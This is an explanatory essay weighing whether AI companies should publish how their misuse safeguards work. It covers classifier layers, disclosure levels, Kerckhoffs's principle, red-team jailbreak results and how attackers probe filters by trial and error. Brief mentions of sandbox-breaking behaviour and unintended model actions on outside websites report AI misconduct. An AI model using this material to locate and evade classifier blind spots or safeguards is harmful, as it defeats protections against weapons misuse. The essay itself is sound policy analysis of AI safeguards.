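# Should AI companies publish how their safety systems work? Effects on attackers, rivals and industry practice

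## What a safety architecture is and what companies publish about it

A safety architecture is the set of safeguards around an AI model and the way they fit together. A safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful use of the model, such as a filter that stops an answer about nerve agents before the user sees it. Companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind layer several safeguards because each one misses some harmful use. They also decide how much of the architecture to publish. Some people want them to publish the whole design, some want them to keep the details from attackers, and others want them to give the public an outline and show the rest to vetted reviewers.

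### One request, several safeguards

When a user asks an AI model for an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to break into it, the response depends first on who is asking. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, including in its newest release, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for it through a verification programme, so the limits on access apply before anyone sends a request.

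Say the user has an ordinary account and gets Fable. In a typical system, the message next goes to a classifier, a smaller model that scores a request or an answer and blocks it if the score is above a set threshold. An input classifier checks the message before the main model replies. If the user has written that they want to break into somebody else's server, the classifier will probably block the request.

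A vaguer message goes on to the main model, which is trained to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the previous pair of models, gives some figures for this layer alone. The company tested harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, with the extra production safeguards switched off. The model gave no help with the harm in 94.67% of cases when it ran without added instructions, and in 99.53% when it ran on claude.ai, the consumer site, under standing safety instructions. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged the act but included procedural detail. Still, the model without added instructions failed on about one request in nineteen, and the test used only single messages. A determined user can keep trying to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give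 help its safeguards should have refused. The most sought-after kind is a universal jailbreak, one method that works across many different harmful requests.

A classifier on the output catches some of what remains. Because it checks the answer, it can stop exploit code even when the request looked innocent. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which replies instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Fable 5.2, with Claude Opus 5 taking over on biology.

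Account-level checks work more slowly. One blocked message may come from a student or a worried system administrator, but forty in a night from the same account look more suspicious, and the company can investigate or suspend the account. Companies also use measures that users never encounter directly. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, controls on who gets an exemption from them, a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report weaknesses), threat intelligence, rapid response to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). A thief who had the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

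These layers sometimes block harmless work, an error called a false positive. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that some false positives would continue. In early testing of Fable 5.2, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may be right, but the drop in blocks doesn't show it, because a looser filter would also block less.

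### Five levels of detail

A company that writes about its safeguards can stop at any of five depths.

1. A safeguard exists. In December 2025, as Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported, OpenAI described its strategy as to "mitigate risk through layered safety stack". A reader learns that there are layers and nothing about them.
2. The outline, meaning which safeguards there are and in what order they act. For cyber misuse, Anthropic describes two stages: a first check screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks cyber related, and a separate trained model then helps decide whether to block the conversation.
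3. How the safeguard is built. Here a company explains its method, for instance where the training examples for a classifier came from and which kinds of misuse it weighted most heavily. Research papers usually go this far, among them Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, on which it modelled the cyber safeguards.
4. How well it performs and where it fails. Ordinary examples are the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches, the share of harmless ones that it stops by mistake, and the results of red teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to find its weaknesses.
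5. The thresholds, rules, training data or weights. This is the exact score at which a classifier blocks a message, the full rulebook it applies, the examples it learned from, or the classifier itself as a file that anyone could run at home.

A company can publish information at one level without publishing the levels below it. For example, it can report a failure rate (level four) without revealing how it built the filter (level three). It can also publish part of level five for practical reasons. Anthropic publicly states that Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code but will block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most software ships. Anthropic blocks searches of binaries because it considers them more commonly an attacker's technique. Paying customers need to know this rule, but they don't need the full set of examples from which the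 classifier learned to apply it.

The word "threshold" can be confusing at level five because it has two meanings. A classifier's threshold is the score above which it blocks something. Companies also use the word for a level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and they publish these capability thresholds quite freely. Anthropic's CB-1, for example, covers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. An attacker learns little about the filters from that definition.

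### Designs and flaws

Publishing a safeguard's design is different from publishing a flaw in it. The design is how the safeguard is meant to work, and a description of it stays true as long as the company uses that design. A flaw is a particular way the safeguard fails. Once the company repairs a flaw, a description of it loses most of its value to an attacker, so it makes sense to fix the flaw before publishing it.

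Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on chats with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of these chats at 133 million. The gap had closed before the public read about it, so the disclosure informed readers of a serious failure in coverage without giving anyone a way to exploit it.

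Software engineers routinely give each publicly known vulnerability a number in a shared catalogue, the CVE list, so that everyone can refer to the same fault. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar identifier for AI, the AI Safety Hazard ID, which developers could use to record flaws they have fixed. Recording a flaw this way would not require a developer to publish the design of its safety system.

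The distinction is harder to draw at level four. Red teamers' success rate shows that flaws exist, while the transcript of a successful attempt reveals the flaw itself. Most published results are success rates, with some description of the attempts.

Sometimes publishing details would expose flaws in another organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude had done things it should not have on outside websites. The company left out the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason.

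### Where the details appear and who reads them

The best-known document is the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that a company publishes with the model. Anthropic and OpenAI issue them. Google issues a shorter document called a model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) defines model cards as essential information on a model, "including known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". Microsoft writes "transparency notes" for its Copilot products. By 2025 Meta had 22 system cards, written for general readers, on topics such as how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat complain that the variety of formats makes products hard to compare.

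A safety framework is less tied to one model. It sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and it usually comes before the model does. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the core parts of such a document as the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk, a procedure for detecting when a model reaches them, and plans for mitigation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Companies now write some of these documents because of legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and presented it as an explanation of how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union.

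Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. These cover all its models at once and include more on the safeguards than a system card has room for. The public copy of the August report seems to be redacted, since the file that the Fable 5.1 card links to has "Redacted" in its name. In May 2025 Anthropic also published a report on safeguards alone, with sections on large-scale red teaming of earlier classifiers and on how well its rapid response to jailbreaks worked. The other publications are research papers, which tend to be the best source on how a classifier is built, and incident reports, which tend to be the best source on what went wrong.

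Anyone can read these documents, and readers want different things from them. Attackers look for weak points. Rivals may want to avoid having to work out the same methods themselves. Regulators compare what a company does with what it promised or what the law requires, and customers who do security work want to know whether the filters will interfere with their work.

Outside researchers read what companies publish to check their reasoning, and often find that a criterion is missing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the card for Anthropic's November release and agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, the company's second biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. He then asked what kind of higher score would have crossed it. Anthropic could answer that without telling an attacker anything about a classifier, because the question is about a capability threshold.

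### What companies published in late 2026

The Fable 5.1 card, dated 1 September, is fairly detailed, with material at levels two and three of the five. Its outline of the cyber safeguards and its list of protections against chemical and biological misuse are level two. Its paragraph on training, which is level three, describes how Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, added variants that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, generated further attacks with automated red teamers, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

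Most of the card's detail on safeguards is at level four. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 candidate breaks, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted use. Fable 5.1 alone produced no working end-to-end exploit, but four of the other ten breaks ended in a working exploit with a second model's help. A second firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from a third firm, Gray Swan, got useful information on two of 200 questions that were harmful or dual-use (useful for attack or defence). These results fit Anthropic's conclusion that jailbreaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". However, readers have to rely on Anthropic for the results, because it contracted the first two firms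 and the card is its own account of what all three found.

At level five, the card gives the rule on source code and binaries and refers to a separate public framework that classifies cyber tasks as prohibited, high-risk or benign. Its section on cyber mitigations gives no blocking score and none of the training examples.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Its summary reports that the cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5 and are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. It also reports a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while the company works on false positives, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic calls a jailbreak critical only if it is easy to find, is easy to turn into an attack, and works across many tasks on a highly capable model. These are level-four statements, although a comparison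 with another model is less informative than a rate.

Anthropic keeps a Transparency Hub with summaries for people who will not read a 200-page card. The October 2026 entries stay at level one on the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) states that automated filters exist and what they are for. The same page is at level four on trained refusals. Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's small model, refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests in a test without the extra safeguards, compared with 66.6% for its predecessor.

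By contrast, version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, is mainly about when a model needs mitigation. From the parts named above, a reader learns that safeguards will exist (level one) and what will trigger them. Google DeepMind puts evaluation results and mitigation plans in a separate safety report for each model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory look at misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Mitigation plans belong at level two. Evaluation results belong at level four only when the evaluations test the safeguards, and many tests in these reports measure what the model can do without them.

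OpenAI published an overview of its own risk management in November 2026.

A company can be open about its safeguards without being open about the model itself. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) notes that Anthropic published a lengthy system card when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, but did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, or the training data and methods. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold such details, whether or not they are worried about attackers, and the same reasons can apply to a good classifier.

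### The questions in dispute

How far down the five levels a company should go depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether attackers who know a safeguard's design get past it more often, or sooner, than attackers who have to guess. The second is whether rivals would save money by copying what the company publishes, or win customers by spending less on safety themselves. The third is whether publication by one company raises the industry baseline, which is the least that companies in an industry do, or are expected to do, for safety.

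## The case for publishing the design in full

People who want AI companies to publish the whole safety architecture usually start with a comparison to cryptography. Cryptographers expect the maker of a cipher to publish how it works, and they distrust a maker who refuses. Advocates of publication want the same standard for the filters that stop an AI model from helping someone make a nerve agent.

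### Kerckhoffs and open design

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second was that the system, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and machines, must not need to be secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The key, a word or number that the correspondents agree on and can change, still had to stay secret.

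Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army that gives a secret code book to many officers risks losing it whenever one of them goes into battle, so in effect only commanders-in-chief could use ciphers. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. He also wanted officers to learn how to break ciphers, because otherwise they would keep making the blunders that give away a key.

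Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version of the principle, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys and everything else should be considered public knowledge. This is a rule about design, and an engineer can follow it by assuming that the enemy knows everything except the keys, without publishing anything. Advocates who cite the principle in support of publication therefore also have to show that publishing does some good.

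In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included "open design" among eight design principles, and Levchenko was still teaching it to computer security students in 2017 (*Principles*). The principle is that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that many reviewers could then examine the system without weakening it, and that sceptical users could check whether it was good enough for their purposes. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. This last reason is weaker for AI safeguards, because a classifier runs on the company's own servers and users see only what it blocks.

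"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" acknowledges in a footnote that not everyone accepted open design, especially people used to military security. Some agreed that a system shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance but still wanted to keep the design secret, because an attacker who has to guess is more likely to get caught.

Cryptographers came to accept openness largely through experience. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, wrote that open analysis of ciphers had repeatedly exposed weaknesses their inventors had missed.

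### Lessons from computer security

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers could learn from this history. They concede that hiding a design can help "in a technical sense", because an attacker first has to work out how the system functions. But they object to security by obscurity, which means relying on attackers' ignorance of the design for protection, because they think it creates false confidence and leads to worse designs over the years.

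Hall and colleagues draw three lessons, starting with threat models. A threat model states which attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which attacks it does not cover. Security engineers treat it as part of the product's specification. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have made progress on describing what their systems guarantee, but less on describing what the systems don't guarantee. They want a description complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the system covers it. Anthropic's public rule on source code and binaries is a small step in that direction.

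More people looking at a system will also find more of its faults. The American standards agency NIST chooses ciphers through multi-round competitions that require every entrant to publish a full description. Companies now use ciphers that have survived this kind of testing even in products whose overall design they keep secret. When researchers find a flaw, they normally tell the developer first and delay publication to allow time for a repair. AI researchers have a harder time because the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

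Most people can't judge an encryption method, but they trust one whenever they type in a card number, often one that a bank or an employer chose for them. Customers who can't judge security don't demand it, so companies have little reason to provide it or to be open about it. Hall and colleagues think the same is true of AI and that laws or regulation could help.

None of this commits them to publishing everything. They describe openness as a way of deciding what to tell whom, and say it does not require "disclosure of every last detail of a system". Someone who wants full publication can use their arguments but can't say that they support it.

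### The anonymisation case

Their main example is anonymisation, which means removing identifying details from data so that others can use it safely. Organisations once trusted it enough to post "anonymised" census records, student data and Netflix viewing histories online. From around 2000, researchers showed that they could identify people in such data. Latanya Sweeney did it with American medical records, using only dates of birth, gender and postcodes.

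Some experts had already voiced doubts, but organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers demonstrated real attacks. Organisations now seem less willing to publish data that would do damage if someone identified the people in it. This research also led to differential privacy, a mathematical framework that lets designers calculate certain risks of identification and weigh them against the usefulness of the data.

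This is good evidence that public criticism can correct a whole field's false confidence. It is weaker evidence for publishing designs, because the researchers mostly published flaws. It also shows a risk of openness, since nobody could take back the data the organisations had already posted.

### Where AI differs

Hall and colleagues find four differences between AI and other security-critical systems. With most software, a company can publish the program and keep its users' data private. An AI model's behaviour depends on its training data, so outsiders can't analyse it properly from the untrained model alone, but publishing the data may expose private material. It is less clear whom a researcher should tell about a flaw in an AI model. If a model repeats private text it has memorised, the interests of the developer, the text's owner and the people it describes may conflict. Trade-offs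 are also harder because better privacy can mean worse performance and one change can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

The fourth difference is the most awkward for full publication. Developers train many AI systems, including their safeguards, to do well on some numerical measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Publishing the measure could therefore make the system work less well, and Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in computer security. They still see important benefits in openness here, because a description without the measures omits much of how the system works. A classifier's score is one such measure, and a person who knows exactly what raises it could use that knowledge to get past the classifier.

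### What outsiders could do with a full design

Advocates have several separate arguments for publishing, and some of them need less detail than others.

1. Outsiders find flaws that insiders miss. Staff tend to test for the failures they already have in mind. Anthropic does pay outside firms such as Trajectory Labs to attack its safeguards, but only for a limited time. If the company published its methods in full, a university group could build its own version of a classifier and study it for a year without asking permission. An attacker could build the same copy, so the argument depends on honest researchers finding more than attackers do and on the company repairing what they report.

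2. Other companies can copy what works. A small developer may have nobody who knows how to train a good classifier, and a published method would save it many failed attempts. The public would benefit too, because a person whom one company blocks can take the same request to another. Copying requires detail at level three, on how the safeguard is built, since an outline is not enough to work from. Publication only makes copying possible, though, and whether companies actually do it is a matter for evidence.

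3. People can check a published claim and hold the company to it. OpenAI's phrase "layered safety stack" promised almost nothing that a regulator could catch the company failing to do. A full description would give regulators, journalists and former employees something to compare with the facts. But a description can be accurate and still not match what is running. A reader with the complete design would have had no way of knowing that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were not running on its contractors' chats. Finding that gap required access to the company's systems.

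4. Secrecy hides weak safeguards as well as strong ones. Kerckhoffs told a story about a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry on a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it. The officer read the message within a few hours. (Fortunately for the ministry's secrets, he was the minister's son.) AI customers are in a similar position to that minister before the test. If every company keeps quiet, they can't tell a good filter from a poor one, and a company gains little by paying for a better one. However, independent test results would expose a weak filter without any account of how it works, so this argument mostly supports openness at level four.

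### The AI 2040 proposal

AI 2040, a 2026 scenario of future AI development with policy papers attached, takes the most far-reaching version of this position. It favours a plan in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development and verify each other's compliance. As part of that plan, it recommends "total research transparency", under which the public could immediately see almost all research at the leading AI projects, including algorithms, code and documentation. Anyone could also buy computing time in the research datacentres and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as a company's own researchers.

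Even under this plan, companies would keep the model weights and some of the training data and settings secret, in a database that no human could view directly. Datacentres would also limit outgoing information to about one megabyte per second to make the weights harder to steal.

The authors compared this with narrower schemes by asking whether secret AI projects or bad regulation worried them more, and chose bad regulation. They argue that officials judging a company's safety case now have to consult the company's own staff, who have a conflict of interest, because few others have seen the latest evidence. If the evidence were public, outside experts could catch mistakes. They also expect companies to race less, since rivals would see any new algorithm immediately, and think a company or government would find it much harder to train a hidden agenda into a model.

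The main drawback they list is that secret projects would get the algorithms. They estimate that about 67% of algorithms would leak under total transparency, 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary and only redacted reports came out, and 14% if the researchers could neither leave nor communicate. They call these figures very rough and say that they are not security experts. If the estimates are roughly right, redaction prevents fewer leaks than one might expect, because researchers remember the ideas when they leave. They also worry that companies would avoid research with embarrassing results, such as tests for misbehaviour, if the results couldn't be kept private. They expect the leading companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose the plan.

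These costs and benefits mostly concern the algorithms that make models more capable. The plan includes filters against misuse, but the authors don't count helping people get past those filters as one of its main costs. They also assume that every leading company publishes at once. A company that published alone today would give its work to its rivals and get nothing in return.

### The missing key

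Kerckhoffs could let the enemy have the machine because the key was still secret. A modern cipher might use a key of 128 random binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A computer that tried a trillion every second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all. If a key leaks, its owner can generate another at once, and the published design is as safe as before.

*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks. They can also calculate how hard a randomly chosen key is to guess, which nobody can do for a design. Gantmann and Akhawe make a related point in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. They write that people who quote Kerckhoffs's second requirement often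 forget the third, which is that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will.

A trained classifier has no obvious equivalent. It has learned from many examples where to draw the line between harmful and harmless messages, and its protection depends entirely on where that line is. Someone who knows the line well enough to avoid it needs nothing else to get past the classifier. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, have also doubted that lessons from software disclosure carry over to AI.

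Advocates can reply that a classifier does have secrets that a company can replace: its blocking threshold, rules and weights. Each resembles a key in some respects. The company would publish everything else and change these three whenever they leaked.

The threshold is the easiest to change, since it is a single number, but it has few useful values. One random key protects a message as well as another, whereas lowering the threshold blocks more harmless requests and raising it lets more harmful ones through. A harmful message that the classifier scores as harmless will also get past any threshold that customers would tolerate.

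A company can rewrite its rules quickly too, although it may have to retrain the classifier. But rules are easy to guess. Everyone expects a rule against helping to make nerve agents, and paying customers need to know many of the less obvious ones.

A classifier's weights are the closest match to a cryptographic key. Nobody could guess them, and a company can replace them by training a new set. But training takes much longer than generating a key, and a new classifier trained on the same examples may well have the same blind spots. Nobody can calculate how long an attacker would need to find a blind spot, so companies can only hire red teamers and measure how long they take.

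Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys essential, but he thought it was a deceptive advantage that an army couldn't count on during a long campaign. He also pointed out that an enemy who has deciphered one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. A universal jailbreak does similar damage until the company notices and responds.

So the reply is partly right. Companies can replace some of a classifier's secrets, though more slowly than a key, but they can't measure how much protection those secrets give. Keeping thresholds, rules and weights secret also rules out full publication, because they make up most of level five. The argument still supports publishing the first three levels and much of the fourth.

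Kerckhoffs's principle fits other safeguards better. An organisation with access to Claude Mythos 5.2 presumably logs in with credentials that Anthropic can quickly cancel, so explaining how that access system works would probably carry little risk. For classifiers, advocates have a better argument in the legal scholar Peter Swire's point, summarised by Princeton CITP, that secrecy helps little when attackers can easily probe a system to learn how it works. Anyone with an account can send messages to a classifier and see which ones it blocks. How easily they can do this depends on how quickly the account-level checks catch the probing.

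## The case for keeping the details from attackers

A company that publishes a classifier's design gives it to honest researchers and attackers at the same time. The security argument for withholding the design is that attackers would often gain more from it. Withholding is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should stay secure even if attackers know its design, but doesn't require anyone to publish that design.

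### Who gains from publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics drew on arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that security by obscurity was ineffective. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that holding it back was futile.

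Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought AI researchers were borrowing these arguments too readily. They listed the factors that decide whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. They were writing about research that people could misuse, such as text generators, rather than the filters around a model. The factors also apply to filters, but some of them favour publication.

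One factor is whether attackers would discover the knowledge themselves or hear it from each other, in which case publishing it adds little. Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every group could use it, and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A government may be able to reproduce a result that most criminals could not. Anyone whose request is blocked can guess that a filter exists, but very few people could work out which examples it learned from. This factor therefore gives a company little reason to hide the outline of a safeguard and more reason to hide the details.

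To use published details, attackers also have to notice them, understand them and have whatever else the attack requires. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what a company releases. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. The zone has probably widened since 2020, because someone who can't follow a research paper can now ask an AI model to explain it. Published safety material may also reach AI models through their training data.

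Knowledge meant for defence can sometimes help an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a detection system, where knowing the design may help people evade it. A classifier is a detection system, so this is the part of their framework that most clearly supports keeping safeguards secret.

How much defenders gain from publication depends on whether they already have the knowledge and whether publication brings in more people to work on a solution. The main defender of a company's classifier is the company, which already knows the design, so publication can help only through outsiders who look for faults or copy the method.

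The last factor is whether an adequate fix exists and how hard it is to spread. Some weaknesses need only a superficial change, while others are part of how the system works. Shevlane and Dafoe mention a flaw in master-key locks, published in 2003, which building owners could fully remove only by replacing the whole system. Companies that run their own classifiers can spread a fix more easily, because changing the filter on their servers protects every user at once. Once a company has a fix, this factor favours openness.

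### Why the lesson from software may not carry over

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing software flaws often improves security. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves.

Many forms of AI misuse are harder to fix than software flaws because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no patch can change that. A company might try to detect artificial speech, but that could mean monitoring private calls and raising false alarms about real ones.

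Attackers can also train their systems against a detector. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, which writes fake news articles, and a system to detect them. When they removed the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder for it to detect unless they retrained it on many such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as one reason not to make detectors freely available.

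They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publication does in computer security. They call the analysis preliminary, and it leaves out the other benefits of publication, including scientific progress and the chance to hold laboratories accountable. The argument about detectors applies directly to classifiers, but the argument about social habits matters less because a classifier is software that its owner can change.

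*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that computer security "strongly suggests" that security through obscurity will not work for AI. Shevlane and Dafoe warned about this kind of inference. However, the experts use it to recommend coordinated disclosure of flaws, and they say companies can safely publish general details about risks. A company could do both without publishing how its classifiers work.

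### Weaknesses without a quick patch

A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code. A classifier's mistakes come from its weights, so its developer usually has to retrain it on new examples and then check that it hasn't become worse at something else.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but an attack that reveals a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. If a published design helped someone find such a weakness, the company might know about it for months before it could fix it.

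The same report has evidence that many repairs are quick. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from a past red-teaming exercise, split them by date, and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. However, false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

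This is encouraging, but both halves came from the same exercise, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a new kind of attack would. Anthropic expects some future methods to get around such repairs entirely. Its record since then is good. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company said it had fixed every jailbreak found by its bug bounty and outside red teamers except the latest, which it was working on. So the lack of a quick patch is a reason to withhold details that could expose a fundamental weakness, but a weak reason to withhold everything.

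### When one success may be enough

A biology classifier that stops 99% of would-be attackers may still let through the one who starts a pandemic, so a success rate that is good for a spam filter may not be enough. Anthropic notes that robust defences against biological weapons are harder to build than defences against cyberattacks, and that there may be no early warning of an attack.

When an attack could kill many people, even a small change in its probability matters. If publishing a design raised the chance of an attack that killed a million people by one in 10,000, the expected toll would be 100 more deaths, which is a large harm to weigh against the benefit of a more informative system card. But nobody can measure a change that small, and publication might reduce the chance of an attack by just as much if an outside researcher read the design and found a flaw that the company had missed.

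An attacker also needs much more than a successful jailbreak. Anthropic expects that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the jailbreak would have to keep working and the answers stay accurate. Most of the jailbreaks it has examined seem to make the model less capable. In 2025 it predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly known on at most about 10 to 20% of days. By February 2026 it had not learned of any public universal jailbreak since it introduced the stronger classifiers.

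Someone might get a detailed plan in one short conversation and carry it out with no further help. Anthropic considers this less likely than a long project, but says it can't be confident. If it is wrong, fast repairs would offer much less protection, and the case for withholding details would be stronger.

### Secrecy as one layer among several

Secrecy can be useful even if a determined attacker would eventually get past it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) helps show why, because it measures safeguards by how long they delay attackers. In its example, a hypothetical developer hires a red team and records how long each member takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get around account bans, then compares the total with the time that attackers, in this case novices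 with less than $30,000, would be willing to spend.

In this model, keeping the design secret would make an attack take longer. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people were each willing to spend 100 hours trying to defeat a filter, but only five of them were willing to spend 200. If secrecy raised the time required from 100 hours to 200, 15 of the 20 would give up.

The extra time also gives the company more chances to notice the attack. An attacker who has to guess will probably send more suspicious messages, and each one may lead to a suspension or give the company a new training example. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used what it learned from them to update its classifiers. An attacker who already knew the design might make fewer mistakes and reveal less.

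But secrecy gives a company time to respond only if it is monitoring for attacks. The Next Web reported that when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors, the setting that disabled them also disabled logging. Around 50,000 people had access to the affected platforms, and no review system checked the traffic that the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely. Keeping the design secret gained Anthropic no time in this case, because nothing would have alerted it to an attacker.

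The protection that secrecy provides is also hard to measure, and secrecy is hard to restore after a leak. If a red team doesn't know the design, its results include whatever protection secrecy provides, so they overstate how well the system would hold up after a leak. A company could check this by comparing the results of a team that has the design documents with those of a team that doesn't. After a leak, the company can retrain a classifier, but people will still know how the original was built. Secrecy is therefore a reasonable extra layer of protection, but the other layers should work without it.

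### What users learn by trial

Ordinary users can find out what a safeguard blocks without reading any documents. A biology student might ask about a virus, get blocked, add some context and try again. After a few attempts, she has a rough idea of what the filter blocks. She may post about it, and other users will add their experiences. People looking for jailbreaks do the same more systematically, and some of them sell the results. For this reason, Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets.

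Attackers can learn only so much by trial and error. They see whether the filter blocked a message, but usually not how close the message was to the threshold. Each attempt takes time and may count against the account, and the knowledge attackers share with each other goes out of date when the company retrains the classifier.

A published rule saves some of this work, mostly for honest users. Anthropic lists examples of what its cyber classifiers should block and explains that it prohibits actions that help attackers far more than defenders. It says the examples describe intended behaviour, which may change. An attacker who reads the list learns what the company is looking for, but not where the classifier fails to follow the rule, which would be much more useful to him.

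Companies can also safely publish some limits of their safeguards. When Anthropic introduced its stronger protections in 2025, it said they were not meant to stop people from getting single, commonly available facts about chemical weapons. Readers learned that the filter had a gap, but the facts were already easy to find. A complete rulebook would be riskier because it would show how the company decides borderline cases.

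Publishing a classifier's blocking threshold helps an attacker very little unless the attacker can also see the scores. If a company announced that its classifier blocks any message that scores above 0.8, an attacker who could see the scores would know how much closer each new attempt had come to getting through.

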